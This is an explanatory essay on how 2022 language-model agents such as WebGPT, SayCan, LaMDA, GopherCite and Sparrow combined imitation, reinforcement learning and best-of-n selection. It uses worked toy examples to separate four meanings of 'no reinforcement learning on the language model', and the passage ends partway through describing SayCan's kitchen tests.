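# What "no reinforcement learning on the language model" meant in the acting systems of 2022

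## Four things the phrase can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. From late 2021, several research groups connected such models to search engines, calculators and robots. In these "acting systems", software around the model carried out parts of its output as actions and usually fed the results back to it as new text. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) described a model at OpenAI that used a text-only web browser to research questions. In April 2022, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) described SayCan, which used a language model to pick the next step for a robot in a kitchen. In May, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend et al., 2022) described software at AI21 Labs that passes each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator. In October, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) described a model that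 wrote short thoughts between actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page.

Researchers tend to group these systems together as language models that acted. Yao and colleagues already name WebGPT and SayCan together, and a spring 2026 Princeton NLP lecture still covers SayCan and ReAct side by side. A common summary adds that there was no reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, on the language model. This wording is shorthand and doesn't come from any single paper. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) come close to it in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, where they write that early tool use relied on prompts or supervised training. But Yao and colleagues describe WebGPT as dependent on human feedback for RL, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists WebGPT among the applications of that method.

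Training differed from one system to the next. WebGPT used imitation learning, RL and selection from up to 64 answers. SayCan paired a language model with a separate estimator trained with RL. ReAct and MRKL mostly left the model unchanged and relied on prompting. Whether "no reinforcement learning on the language model" is true of any of these systems depends on what the phrase rules out, and it has at least four possible meanings.

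### One choice, trained in several ways

Suppose someone asks a model who won last night's match, and the surrounding program accepts only two outputs. "Search" sends the question to a search engine, and the model then writes an answer from the results. "Answer" makes the model reply immediately. The numbers that follow are invented.

What a model does with the question depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Pretraining sets them. The network runs over an enormous body of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. As Lambert sets out, the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

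$$P_\theta(x)=\prod_{t} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of this quantity. A model with no other training is a base model. Suppose the base model gives the two permitted words, "search" and "answer", probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it writes. If someone adds three similar questions to it, each followed by the word "search", the probability that the model gives "search" may rise from 0.2 to 0.7. Those three questions are in-context examples. They don't change the model's weights, and the probability returns to 0.2 without them. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while people build and run an acting system around it.

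The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Yao and colleagues write it as $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the context $c_t$, which is everything observed and done so far. By that definition, the base model's probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 already form a policy, though a poor one, and a better prompt improves how the system acts without any training.

Behavior cloning does change the weights. People perform the task, a program records their actions, and supervised training (training on inputs paired with the desired output) makes those actions more probable. If the demonstrator searched and the model gave "search" a probability of 0.2, the loss for that step is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$. It falls to about 0.1 once that probability reaches 0.9. The outcome doesn't affect the training, so a demonstrator who typed "answer" and got the match wrong would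 push the model toward "answer" just as strongly. Nakano and colleagues needed demonstrations because a model with only pretraining does not know the format of valid browser commands. Zhang and colleagues call pretraining itself behavior cloning, which is reasonable because the loss is the same and the recorded behavior is other people's writing.

In RL there need be no demonstrator. The model produces actions, something scores the results with a number, the reward, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded actions more probable. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random and ends up, after many trials, heating the room when it is cold. For the match question, let the reward be 1 for a correct final answer, and suppose that searching leads to one 90%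 of the time and replying at once 30%. The base model's expected reward is then

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42.$$

The simplest update rule that Zhang and colleagues describe, REINFORCE, moves the weights in proportion to

$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and the last factor is the direction in weight space that makes action $a$ more probable in situation $s$. With a baseline of 0.42, a search that ends in a correct answer comes out 0.58 above it, so "search" gains probability. A wrong reply without a search comes out 0.42 below, so "answer" loses some. Repeated many times, this carries the expected reward from 0.42 toward 0.9, though no one ever showed the model a search.

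A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. In the example, the value is 0.42 before the first move, 0.9 just after "search" and 0.3 just after "answer". These are also the chances of success because, as Ahn and colleagues point out, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount for delay, the value of a situation is the probability of succeeding from it. Researchers can learn a value function by RL and then use it to guide a policy that came from another source.

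Checking a match result is easy. For a paragraph explaining why some words count as rude, no such check exists, and builders train a reward model instead. People compare pairs of outputs, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Nakano and colleagues scale the scores so that the gap between two of them fixes the probability of a preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

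A lead of one point therefore means labelers would choose A about 73% of the time. Training the reward model is supervised learning, with the human comparisons as labels. The reward model becomes part of RL only if someone trains a policy against its scores, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the strict sense.

The usual algorithm for that last step in 2022 was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the policy. Builders generally added a second restraint, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because a reward model is only an approximation and hard optimization finds outputs that score well and are not good. The quantity to maximize becomes

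$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the best policy for the match question always searches. With $\beta = 0.1$ it searches 99% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$ only about 45%, so a policy that has been through RL can still look a good deal like the model it started from.

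### Where learning can enter

An acting system has five places where learning, or something that serves the same purpose, can come in. Pretraining is the earliest. After that, a company often does general instruction tuning, which trains the base model to follow requests through supervised learning, RL or both. This may happen long before anyone thinks of attaching a search engine. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this general RL from RL on acting. In general RL, an episode is one prompt, one reply and one score. In RL on acting, the model takes a series of actions, receives observations between them, and is rewarded according to how the task goes. A model may have had a lot of general RL without any RL on acting.

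The third place where training can happen is on the acting task itself, by cloning or by RL. The fourth is in a separate component. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives half of its classification to cases where the language model stays frozen and builders train the tools around it, such as retrievers, planners or memory modules. The rest of a system may therefore be trained even when its language model is frozen. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that contained a frozen language model and was trained by RL, entirely through interaction with its environment.

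The last case is selection at run time. In best-of-n, the system draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Lambert stresses that this leaves the underlying model unmodified, but it can still change what the system does. Suppose the base model, which chooses "search" with probability 0.2, makes 16 complete attempts at the match question, and the reward model always prefers an answer that rests on a search. The system then returns such an answer whenever at least one attempt included a search, which happens with probability $1-0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. Nakano and colleagues therefore treat best-of-n as an alternative way of optimizing against the reward model, one that uses computing time on each question but needs no further training.

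### The readings

"No reinforcement learning on the language model" can be a loose or a strict way of making any of these claims:

1. *No RL on the language model for the acting task.* No RL algorithm changed the language model's weights by means of rewards for the actions that the system takes.
2. *No RL at any point in the language model's history.* No RL algorithm changed those weights for any purpose, by anyone, up to the moment the system ran.
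3. *No RL anywhere in the system.* The same holds for every component, value functions and robot controllers included, and for each component's own history.
4. *No reward signal used in any way.* No score or verdict on the quality of outputs or actions helped to shape what the system does, be it through RL, through the filtering of training data or through selection at run time.

The list runs from weakest to strongest, and a system that meets one condition also meets every condition above it. RL needs a reward, so a system without any reward signal has no RL in it, and a system with no RL in it has none on its language model, which is one of its components. The converse does not hold, so showing that nobody applied PPO to the search task establishes only the weakest claim.

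Six miniature systems, all built for the match question, show how the readings come apart.

| Invented system | No RL for the acting task | No RL in the model's history | No RL anywhere | No reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with three worked examples in its prompt | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Base model cloned on 500 human demonstrations | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Prompted base model; a reward model keeps the best of 16 answers | holds | holds | holds | fails |
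| Prompted base model beside a small network, trained by RL, that estimates whether a search will succeed | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Prompted chat model whose maker had earlier used PPO to make it polite | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Model trained by PPO to choose between "search" and "answer" | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The top two rows get the same marks although one builder retrained the model and the other left it unchanged. Whether a model is frozen is a separate question from whether it has had RL, though people often confuse the two. The cloned model would have failed the strictest reading if its builder had discarded demonstrations that ended in a wrong answer, because a judgment about outcomes would then have shaped the training data.

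The polite chat model is a difficult case. Its maker never rewarded it for searching, but PPO changed the weights that produce its polite phrasing, and those same weights determine the probability of "search". PPO may have made searching more likely, less likely, or about as likely as before. The label "no RL for the acting task" is accurate in all three cases.

To classify a real system, we need to know which weights training changed, what signal it used, what task it was for, and when it happened. Jiang and colleagues sort methods by the first two, the component and the signal. The task and date matter for cases like the chat model, whose language model weights were trained for polite conversation using a reward model's scores, some time before the builder of the acting system obtained it. Without the task and date, it looks the same as the model in the bottom row.

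The question misses selection at run time, which changes no weights. The strictest reading therefore also requires asking whether anything scored the outputs before one of them took effect. "When" is likely to be the hardest part to answer from published papers, because researchers who borrow a model can report exactly what they did to it but may know little about what its supplier did before.

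## WebGPT: imitation, reinforcement learning and choosing the best of 64 answers

WebGPT is unusually well documented. Nakano and colleagues started from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, did the later training themselves and published the settings for each stage. They used three sizes of GPT-3, and most of their results are for the largest, which has 175 billion weights. The model answered questions from ELI5, a dataset of questions that Reddit users had posted to the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each answer was about a paragraph long and cited passages from web pages.

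### The text browser

The model received web pages as plain text. Before each step, software gave it a written summary of the browser's state, including the question, the part of the current page around the cursor and the past actions. The model then had to output one command. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a numbered link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, return to the top or to the previous page, or quote a passage. It could also stop browsing, either to start on the answer or to skip the question as nonsensical or controversial. Any other text counted as an invalid action, which had no effect but still used up one of a limited number of steps.

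Every step started with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was what the summary recorded. To use a passage later, the model had to quote it while the page was open, and the software stored the quote with the page's title and domain. Browsing stopped when the model ended it, when the steps ran out (100 in the main evaluations) or when the stored quotes reached a maximum length. If there was at least one quote, the model then wrote its answer from only the question and the quotes.

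To prevent copying, the team removed search results from Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

### Copying people

GPT-3 could already read a page and write a paragraph, but it didn't know the format of the browser's commands. RL would have had trouble starting from there, because a model that produces only invalid commands never reaches an answer to score. Demonstrations could teach the format, but so can worked examples in a prompt, as Yao and colleagues showed ten months later with a simpler set of three commands.

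The team hired contractors to answer questions in a graphical version of the browser, which gave them nearly the same information and actions as the model. They recorded 6,209 demonstrations, 92% of them on ELI5 questions. Each took 15 minutes on average, or about 1,550 hours in total. The team then trained GPT-3 on the recordings using behavior cloning.

Nakano and colleagues trained the 175B model on three passes through the demonstrations. Such training is commonly stopped when the model's predictions on held-out demonstrations no longer improve. They instead used the score that a reward model gave to the answers, which usually kept rising past that point. Every label in the cloned model's training was a human action, but judgments about answer quality also influenced the model by helping to determine when training ended. It therefore does not meet the strictest reading of "no reinforcement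 learning", which excludes any use of a reward signal.

### A reward model and two ways to use it

Nakano and colleagues wrote that training on demonstrations doesn't directly optimize the quality of the answers and is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it copies. They therefore also collected 21,548 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers to the same question, usually both written by models, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Contractors judged whether the references, or common knowledge, supported each claim, and did no research themselves. Each comparison took about ten minutes, so together they took about 3,600 hours, more than twice as long as the demonstrations.

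The team trained the reward model on around 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. The reward model began as a copy of the cloned model, with a new final layer that produced a single number. Its input was the question, the answer and the references, without the searches and clicks that had led to them. A one-point lead in score meant a 73% chance that a labeler would prefer the answer. By coincidence, two labelers also agreed about 73% of the time, so the judgments the reward model had to predict were fairly noisy.

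One way to use the reward model was RL. Starting from the cloned model, the team ran PPO on complete episodes of browsing and answering. The reward for an episode was, in effect,

$$r(\text{question},\text{answer})-0.02\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{BC}}(a_t\mid c_t)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score at the end, $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloned model and the sum runs over every token the model wrote. A token that the new policy favored more strongly than the cloned model did therefore cost a little. The average of the sum is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

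The team stopped the 175B run after 18 iterations of several hours each, when the divergence had reached about 12 nats per episode. The penalty was then only $0.02 \times 12 = 0.24$ points. Nakano and colleagues remark that stopping early partly replaced careful tuning of the penalty, which is consistent with its small size. A typical episode from the new policy was $e^{12}$, or roughly 160,000, times as probable under that policy as under the cloned model. This factor accumulates over all the tokens of a long episode, so the change at any one token could be slight.

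Much of the RL trained the model to write answers. After each episode with browsing, the team inserted 15 more in which the model wrote another answer from the same quotes. They did this because the answering phase explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing did, despite taking many fewer steps. The extra episodes made training about twice as efficient. But the score at the end of a full episode also reinforced the searches, clicks and quotes that came before the answer, so the RL version of WebGPT did use RL to train a language model for the acting task. This training took place with live access to the web, and the team discussed the risk and judged it to be very low.

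The other way to use the reward model was best-of-n, which Nakano and colleagues call rejection sampling. The system made 4, 16 or 64 separate attempts at a question, each with its own browsing. Each attempt could take up to 100 commands, so 64 attempts could take up to 6,400.

### What each method added

Human labelers preferred the RL model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the cloned model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. These rates correspond to leads of about 0.32 and 0.75 points on the reward model's scale, so selection gained more than twice as much as RL did. Taking the best of 64 from the RL model was hardly better than taking it from the cloned one.

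The gap looks odder when we consider how far each method moved the system. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022 about what happens when people optimize an imperfect measure, gives the divergence that best-of-n produces as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=64$ this is about 3.2 nats. RL moved the policy almost four times as far but gained less than half as much. Reaching 12 nats by selection would take more than 400,000 attempts per question. In the same post, OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, RL could typically reach around 10 nats before the outputs began to get worse by the true measure. The WebGPT run ended near that level, and some of its movement may have come from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

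Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations for why best-of-64 did better than RL, but can't tell which matter most. Making many attempts uses more computing time, which may help in itself. The web is also unpredictable, and a system with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and evaluate what it found with hindsight, while the RL model has to choose each click without knowing what it will find. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from cloned models and best-of-n systems, so selection may have been less likely than RL to exploit its errors. PPO also has many settings to tune, while best-of-n has almost none.

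The extra attempts also limit what the comparison can show, because it set one answer from the RL model against the best of 64 from the cloned model, which took far more computing time to produce. RL helps when there is time for only one attempt, and WebGPT reports that it gave some benefit when computing time was scarcer. WebGPT offers two reasons why the benefits of the two methods didn't add together. Both optimize against the same flawed reward model, and RL makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves less to gain from choosing among 64 of them.

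The WebGPT paper reports that the gap between the cloned model and the RL model was at first much larger. Tuning the length of the cloning and the randomness of the cloned model's sampling closed much of it. Part of RL's apparent benefit therefore came from poor tuning of the cloned model, and the 58% is what remained after the team fixed that. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points. If that trend continued, it would take roughly two and a half doublings to match the remaining gain from RL.

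Nakano and colleagues left RL out of their main evaluations "for simplicity", because it added no significant benefit once the system was choosing among several answers. The version of WebGPT they evaluated was the 175B model trained by imitation, with the best of 64 answers selected. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed WebGPT's citations and hired new contractors, who worked from much shorter instructions.

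The WebGPT paper takes the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people shouldn't be expected to beat them. It notes one exception: a clone may be more consistent than the people it copies. The 68% preference for best-of-64 over the clone is better evidence, because both use the same cloned weights and differ only in how the answer is selected.

No RL algorithm changed the weights of this headline system, either in the language model or in the reward model. The system clearly fails the strictest reading but meets all the others, unless choosing the best of 64 is itself a form of RL. The reward model was trained on human comparisons of answers from models that the team had trained with various combinations of methods, mostly cloning and best-of-n, so a minority of those answers probably came from an RL policy.

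### How other researchers described it

In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI wrote that the team had optimized against the reward model "using either reinforcement learning or rejection sampling". This is correct, but readers of the announcement would not learn which method produced the 56%.

Yao and colleagues describe WebGPT twice in the ReAct paper. When explaining their baselines, they write that it uses imitation and RL instead of prompting, which is a fair summary of the project but omits best-of-n. In their section on related work, they write that WebGPT relies on "expensive human feedback for reinforcement learning". The feedback was expensive, but the 3,600 hours of comparisons were used to train a reward model, and the best system used that model to choose among finished answers, without RL.

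The confusion is natural because reinforcement learning (RL) and human feedback usually go together, but WebGPT's best system used human feedback without RL. Other descriptions from early 2022 differ for the same reason. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, characterize WebGPT as a system that learns to imitate humans. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, say that it uses RL from human preferences, like their own system. Each account describes something the team did. Saying that WebGPT involved no RL is the opposite mistake to Yao and colleagues', since the team trained an RL version and reported its results.

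### LaMDA, GopherCite and Sparrow

Google and DeepMind built three comparable systems within about nine months of WebGPT, and they divided the work between imitation, RL and selection differently.

LaMDA, a dialogue model by Thoppilan and colleagues at Google, has up to 137 billion weights. It drafts a reply and then checks it. During the check, the first word of the model's output determines where the rest goes. "TS" sends it to a toolset containing a search system, a calculator and a translator, and "User" sends it to the person in the conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search returns 35, and the model either rewrites the sentence or sends another query.

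LaMDA learned these calls from people. Crowdworkers went through dialogues turn by turn and, where a statement needed checking, ran their own queries with the same tools and rewrote it. Their work produced about 40,000 annotated turns for supervised training. LaMDA generates several candidate replies, drops those with a low learned safety score, and ranks the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they are, giving sensibleness three times the weight of each of the others. The same learned scores were used to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 for further training. LaMDA used no RL at any stage, as Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* when they compare it with their own system. It broadly resembles the headline WebGPT system, which also learned tool use by imitating people and used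 a learned score to choose among outputs.

GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind on a model with 280 billion parameters, did use RL, but it hardly acts. The software sends the user's question to Google unchanged, and the model reads the resulting pages and writes an answer supported by a word-for-word quotation. The model issues no queries or clicks, so RL could improve only its reading and quoting. The team also avoided human demonstrations. They prompted the model with a few examples, asked raters which of its answers were plausible and supported by the quotation, and trained it briefly on the good ones. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers and ran an RL algorithm against it.

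Their results allow a partial check on WebGPT's. The figures are the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, for short factual questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset and for questions from ELI5.

| Questions | Training | One answer | Best of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Supervised | 50.4% | 80.0% (of 64) |
| Natural Questions | Supervised, then RL | 60.9% | 74.8% (of 64) |
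| ELI5 | Supervised | 36.4% | 57.9% (of 64) |
| ELI5 | Supervised, then RL | 46.3% | 66.9% (of 16) |

With one answer per question, RL raised scores by about ten points on both sets. Selecting among several answers helped more, as it had for WebGPT. Menick and colleagues conclude, like Nakano and colleagues, that supervised training beats RL once the system selects among many answers. Their results support this only on Natural Questions. On ELI5, the source of most of WebGPT's questions, the RL version stayed ahead even though it chose among fewer answers. Neither difference is firm, because each figure comes from fewer than 125 questions and has a margin of error of six to eight points either way. Menick and colleagues suggest that RL did worse on Natural Questions because it had made the answers less diverse and because their RL training had favored ELI5 questions.

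Sparrow, from Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, comes closest to RL on acting. It is a dialogue agent built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and it writes its own search queries, which the software sends to Google. During RL the model produced the user's lines, the search queries and the agent's replies in turn, each as a separate episode with its own reward at the end. The reward for a reply included a score for human preference and another for following a set of rules, such as not making threats, while the reward for a query included only the preference score. Sparrow's model received the reward for a query as soon as the query was complete, whereas in WebGPT's RL run the reward for an answer also counted towards the searches that led to it.

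In its best configuration, Sparrow writes four replies without searching and four based on search results, and the reward models pick one of the eight. Comparing the finished replies therefore largely determines whether the answer draws on the web, while RL has shaped the wording of the queries. Here, RL and selection did work better together than separately. Of all the versions Glaese and colleagues tested, RL with a choice among eight replies did best on both human preference and resistance to people trying to make it break its rules.

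Sparrow's language model was trained with RL, although the team changed only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and froze the other 64 to save memory.

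## SayCan: a frozen language model beside a value function trained by reinforcement learning

In SayCan, Ahn and colleagues at Google froze all of the language model's layers, rather than most of them as in Sparrow, and trained other parts of the robot, one of them by RL.

The robot had a mobile base, an arm with seven joints, a two-fingered gripper and a camera. It worked in an office kitchen and could carry out a fixed list of short skills, each with a name such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". People made requests in everyday language, and the system had to turn each one into a series of skills.

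A language model alone is a poor guide to what a robot should do. Google's *Towards Helpful Robots*, a blog post about the project, reports that GPT-3 answered "I spilled my drink, can you help?" by suggesting a vacuum cleaner. The model had no information about whether the kitchen contained one or whether the robot could use it. SayCan limits the language model to skills the robot has. It then combines the model's score for each skill (the "Say" in the name) with an estimate of whether that skill would work at that moment (the "Can"). Ahn and colleagues call this estimate an affordance.

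### The selection rule

The rule follows from two simple assumptions. A skill that fails gets the robot no closer to fulfilling the request, and a skill that succeeds helps only if it was the right thing to do next. So the chance that a skill makes progress on instruction $i$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(\text{progress})=P(\text{success}\mid s)\times P(\text{right step}\mid i)+P(\text{failure}\mid s)\times 0.$$

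The last term vanishes. Ahn and colleagues take the chance of success from the affordance and the chance of being the right step from the language model. If $\ell_\pi$ is the name of skill $\pi$ and $c_\pi$ is the event that the robot completes it, the robot runs the skill

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi\mid s,\ell_\pi)\,p(\ell_\pi\mid i).$$

The language model doesn't write anything to produce its factor. The software takes each skill's name in turn and asks how probable the model finds that exact text as the next line of a dialogue between a person and a robot. The answer is a product over tokens. If the model gives "pick" a probability of 0.6, then "up" 0.99, "the" 0.95 and "sponge" 0.8, the whole name scores about 0.45. (These and the other numbers in this example are invented, apart from the constants in the formulas.)

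Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for something to clean it up. The sponge is on a counter four meters away and the robot can't see it. For picking up objects, a neural network looks at the camera image and gives a value, which SayCan rescales with the formula

$$p_{\text{pick}}=\frac{v-0.2}{0.5-0.2},$$

cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. With no sponge in view the network might give 0.23, which becomes 0.1. The first choice then looks like this:

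| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.288 |
| Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.049 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| Done | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.008 |

On its own, the language model would have chosen to pick up a sponge the robot couldn't reach. With the affordance score included, the robot drives to the counter instead. Ahn and colleagues show the same change of action in one of their recorded runs.

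The software then adds "find a sponge" to the dialogue and scores the skills again. With the sponge in front of the camera, the value network outputs 0.41 for "pick up the sponge", which is rescaled to (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.7. If the language model now gives that skill a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.56 and the arm reaches for the sponge. The cycle continues until "done" has the highest product. Because "done" always has an affordance of 0.1, it outscores a skill with an affordance of 1 only when the language model gives "done" more than ten times that skill's probability.

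The language model's number only roughly represents the chance that a skill is the right step. It is the probability that a certain piece of text comes next, and the probabilities of all possible texts must sum to 1. If someone asks for a drink and five drinks would do equally well, each might get 0.16 while some unhelpful step gets 0.2. Other things being equal, the unhelpful step would be chosen, even though the model put 80% of its probability on fetching a drink.

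The language model also gets no report of what happened when the robot tried a skill. It receives only the original request and the names of the skills chosen so far, and the software adds each name whether or not the skill worked. The state of the kitchen affects the next choice only through the affordances. Ahn and colleagues list among the system's limitations that SayCan can't easily react when a skill fails despite having a high value.

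### How each part learned

For the main results, Ahn and colleagues used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google had trained to predict text. They didn't train it further, but adapted it to the robot with a prompt containing 17 sample requests, each followed by a numbered list of skills ending in "done".

To choose a prompt without running the robot every time, the SayCan team built a text-only simulator that supplied plausible affordances for about 50 requests. SayCan produced a correct and complete plan for 10% of them with no examples in the prompt, 64% with one, 82% with four and 88% with the full 17. Most of the gain from the first example came from learning when to stop, since SayCan got 52% right with no examples if a plan didn't have to end with "done". WebGPT's team had used thousands of human demonstrations to teach a model the format of its commands. SayCan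 needed less teaching of this kind because its model chose from a list and could not produce an invalid command.

In a side experiment, the team changed the prompt so that PaLM first wrote a sentence explaining what the user wanted, then scored the skills. One sample request was for something that isn't a fruit, a kind of request that SayCan had handled badly.

SayCan also contains a second, much smaller language model, a sentence encoder that turns each skill's name into a list of numbers. The networks that control the arm use those numbers to distinguish between skills. The team froze the encoder too, so training the robot's skills changed neither language model.

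The policy that moves the robot's arm to pick things up was trained by behavior cloning. It builds on *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022), an imitation method for robots that must handle many tasks. Human operators held virtual-reality controllers to make the robot's gripper follow their hands, and recorded 68,000 demonstrations on ten robots over 11 months. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, using policies the team had already trained. An attempt counted as a success if two of the three people who watched a video of it agreed that it had succeeded. The team discarded the failures and any attempts in which the robot hit something or disturbed other objects, then added the remaining 12,000 to the demonstrations.

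About 15% of the training data therefore consisted of the robots' own attempts, which were chosen for the imitation policy to copy because they had succeeded. Ahn and colleagues describe the policies that produced those attempts only as "learned". They had trained some policies by imitation and others by RL, so RL may have produced a few of the recordings that the imitation policy learned from.

The value network for picking things up learned by RL. It follows a method that Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *MT-Opt*, developed to teach robots many tasks at once. The network learns a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the reward still to come if the robot makes movement $a$ in situation $s$. Training moves each estimate toward the target

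$$r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward received immediately, $s'$ is the situation after the movement, and $\gamma$ is a discount for delay. Suppose that closing the gripper around a well-placed can lifts it eight times out of ten. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimate for closing the gripper there settles near 0.8. The movement that brought the gripper into position earned no reward itself, but it led to a situation whose best option is worth 0.8, so its own estimate climbs toward 0.8 as well, minus any discount. After enough repetitions the estimate spreads back to the moment when the arm is still raised and the can is merely in view. SayCan needs an estimate at exactly that moment, before the robot commits itself to a skill.

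An arm can move in endless ways, so the program can't check every $a'$ to find the best. Kalashnikov and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which evaluates a random batch of movements, keeps the ones with the highest estimates and draws a new batch close to them.

Learning by trial and error is slow on real robots. Kalashnikov and colleagues mention that an earlier system needed over 500,000 trials to learn grasping. Ahn and colleagues did the trial-and-error training in simulation and used another network to make the simulated camera images look more like photographs. Simulated demonstrations supplied the first successes, and the simulated robot then improved through practice. This training took about 100 hours on 16 of Google's TPUv3 chips, with 3,000 processes running the simulated robots and another 3,000 computing the targets. Training the imitation policy took 27 hours on the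 same number of chips.

This is RL in the ordinary sense, and the network could have controlled the arm by choosing whichever movement had the highest estimate. But the team found that the imitation policies succeeded more often, so they used those to move the arm and kept the RL network for its estimates.

That division creates a mismatch, because the network was trained to estimate how well an RL policy does in a simulated kitchen, and SayCan uses its estimate to predict how well a different policy will do in a real one. The raw values weren't probabilities of success, since they were around 0.2 when picking the object up was impossible and only around 0.5 when it was going to work. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to artifacts of training and set the two limits in the rescaling formula by experiment. Rescaling stretches small differences, so an error of 0.03 in the raw value changes the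 affordance by 0.1. If the raw value is 0.2 or below, the affordance is exactly zero, and the robot won't attempt the skill however high the language model scores it.

### Only one affordance came from RL

According to an appendix in the first version of the SayCan paper, RL supplied the affordances for only one family of skills. The paper's general description of the method gives the impression that RL supplied all the affordances, since it includes the sentence "we use affordance functions obtained from RL value functions".

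| Skills | How the robot carries them out | Affordance |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Policy trained by behavior cloning | Value function trained by RL, rescaled |
| Go to a place, find an object | Standard navigation software | Distance formula |
| Put down an object | Scripted arm movement | Always 1.0 |
| Done | Ends the plan | Always 0.1 |

For navigation, the team assumed that the system already knew where everything was. Ahn and colleagues compute the affordance from the distance $d$ in meters as

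$$p_{\text{go to}}=\frac{100-d}{100},$$

which is 0.95 for a place five meters away. Within one kitchen this hardly distinguishes one destination from another. For putting things down, they reasoned that the language model already knows this can only follow picking something up, so they didn't need a separate estimate. The same appendix also mentions an affordance for putting things down that depends on the state of the gripper, which doesn't quite fit with a constant of 1.0, but neither version involves RL.

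The team also wrote a rule to stop the robot from choosing a skill whose result it has already achieved, such as driving to a table it is standing at. When they later added skills for opening, closing and filling drawers, they again used a rule instead of a learned value, counting every drawer skill as possible if the robot is next to the drawers. SayCan correctly planned all three drawer tasks they tried, but the robot completed only a third of its attempts, mostly because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

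RL also affected steps in which the robot picked nothing up. At each step the system computed a value for every object the robot might pick up, and a low value could lead it to choose another skill. In the sponge example, the robot drives to the counter first because of the RL network, although driving itself involved no RL.

SayCan therefore meets the two weaker readings of "no reinforcement learning on the language model" and fails the two stronger ones. PaLM was not rewarded for the robot's actions, and its earlier training did not use RL either. But another network in the system was trained by RL. Replacing that network with a hand-written rule would still not satisfy the strictest reading, which excludes reward signals of any kind, because the imitation policy's training data had also been filtered for success.

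SayCan resembles WebGPT's best-of-64, which also used a learned score to choose among the language model's options. But WebGPT scored finished answers, while SayCan's score for picking things up was trained with RL and predicts the outcome of an action the robot hasn't taken yet.

### What the kitchen tests measured

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in seven groups. Some asked for a single skill ("let go of the coke can"), some used vague nouns ("bring me a fruit"), and some needed long plans (throwing away a spilled coke and then fetching something to wipe up the mess). Three people judged whether each plan would do what the user asked, and three watched the robot and judged whether it had done so. A plan or a run counted as a success if at least two of its three judges said it was one.

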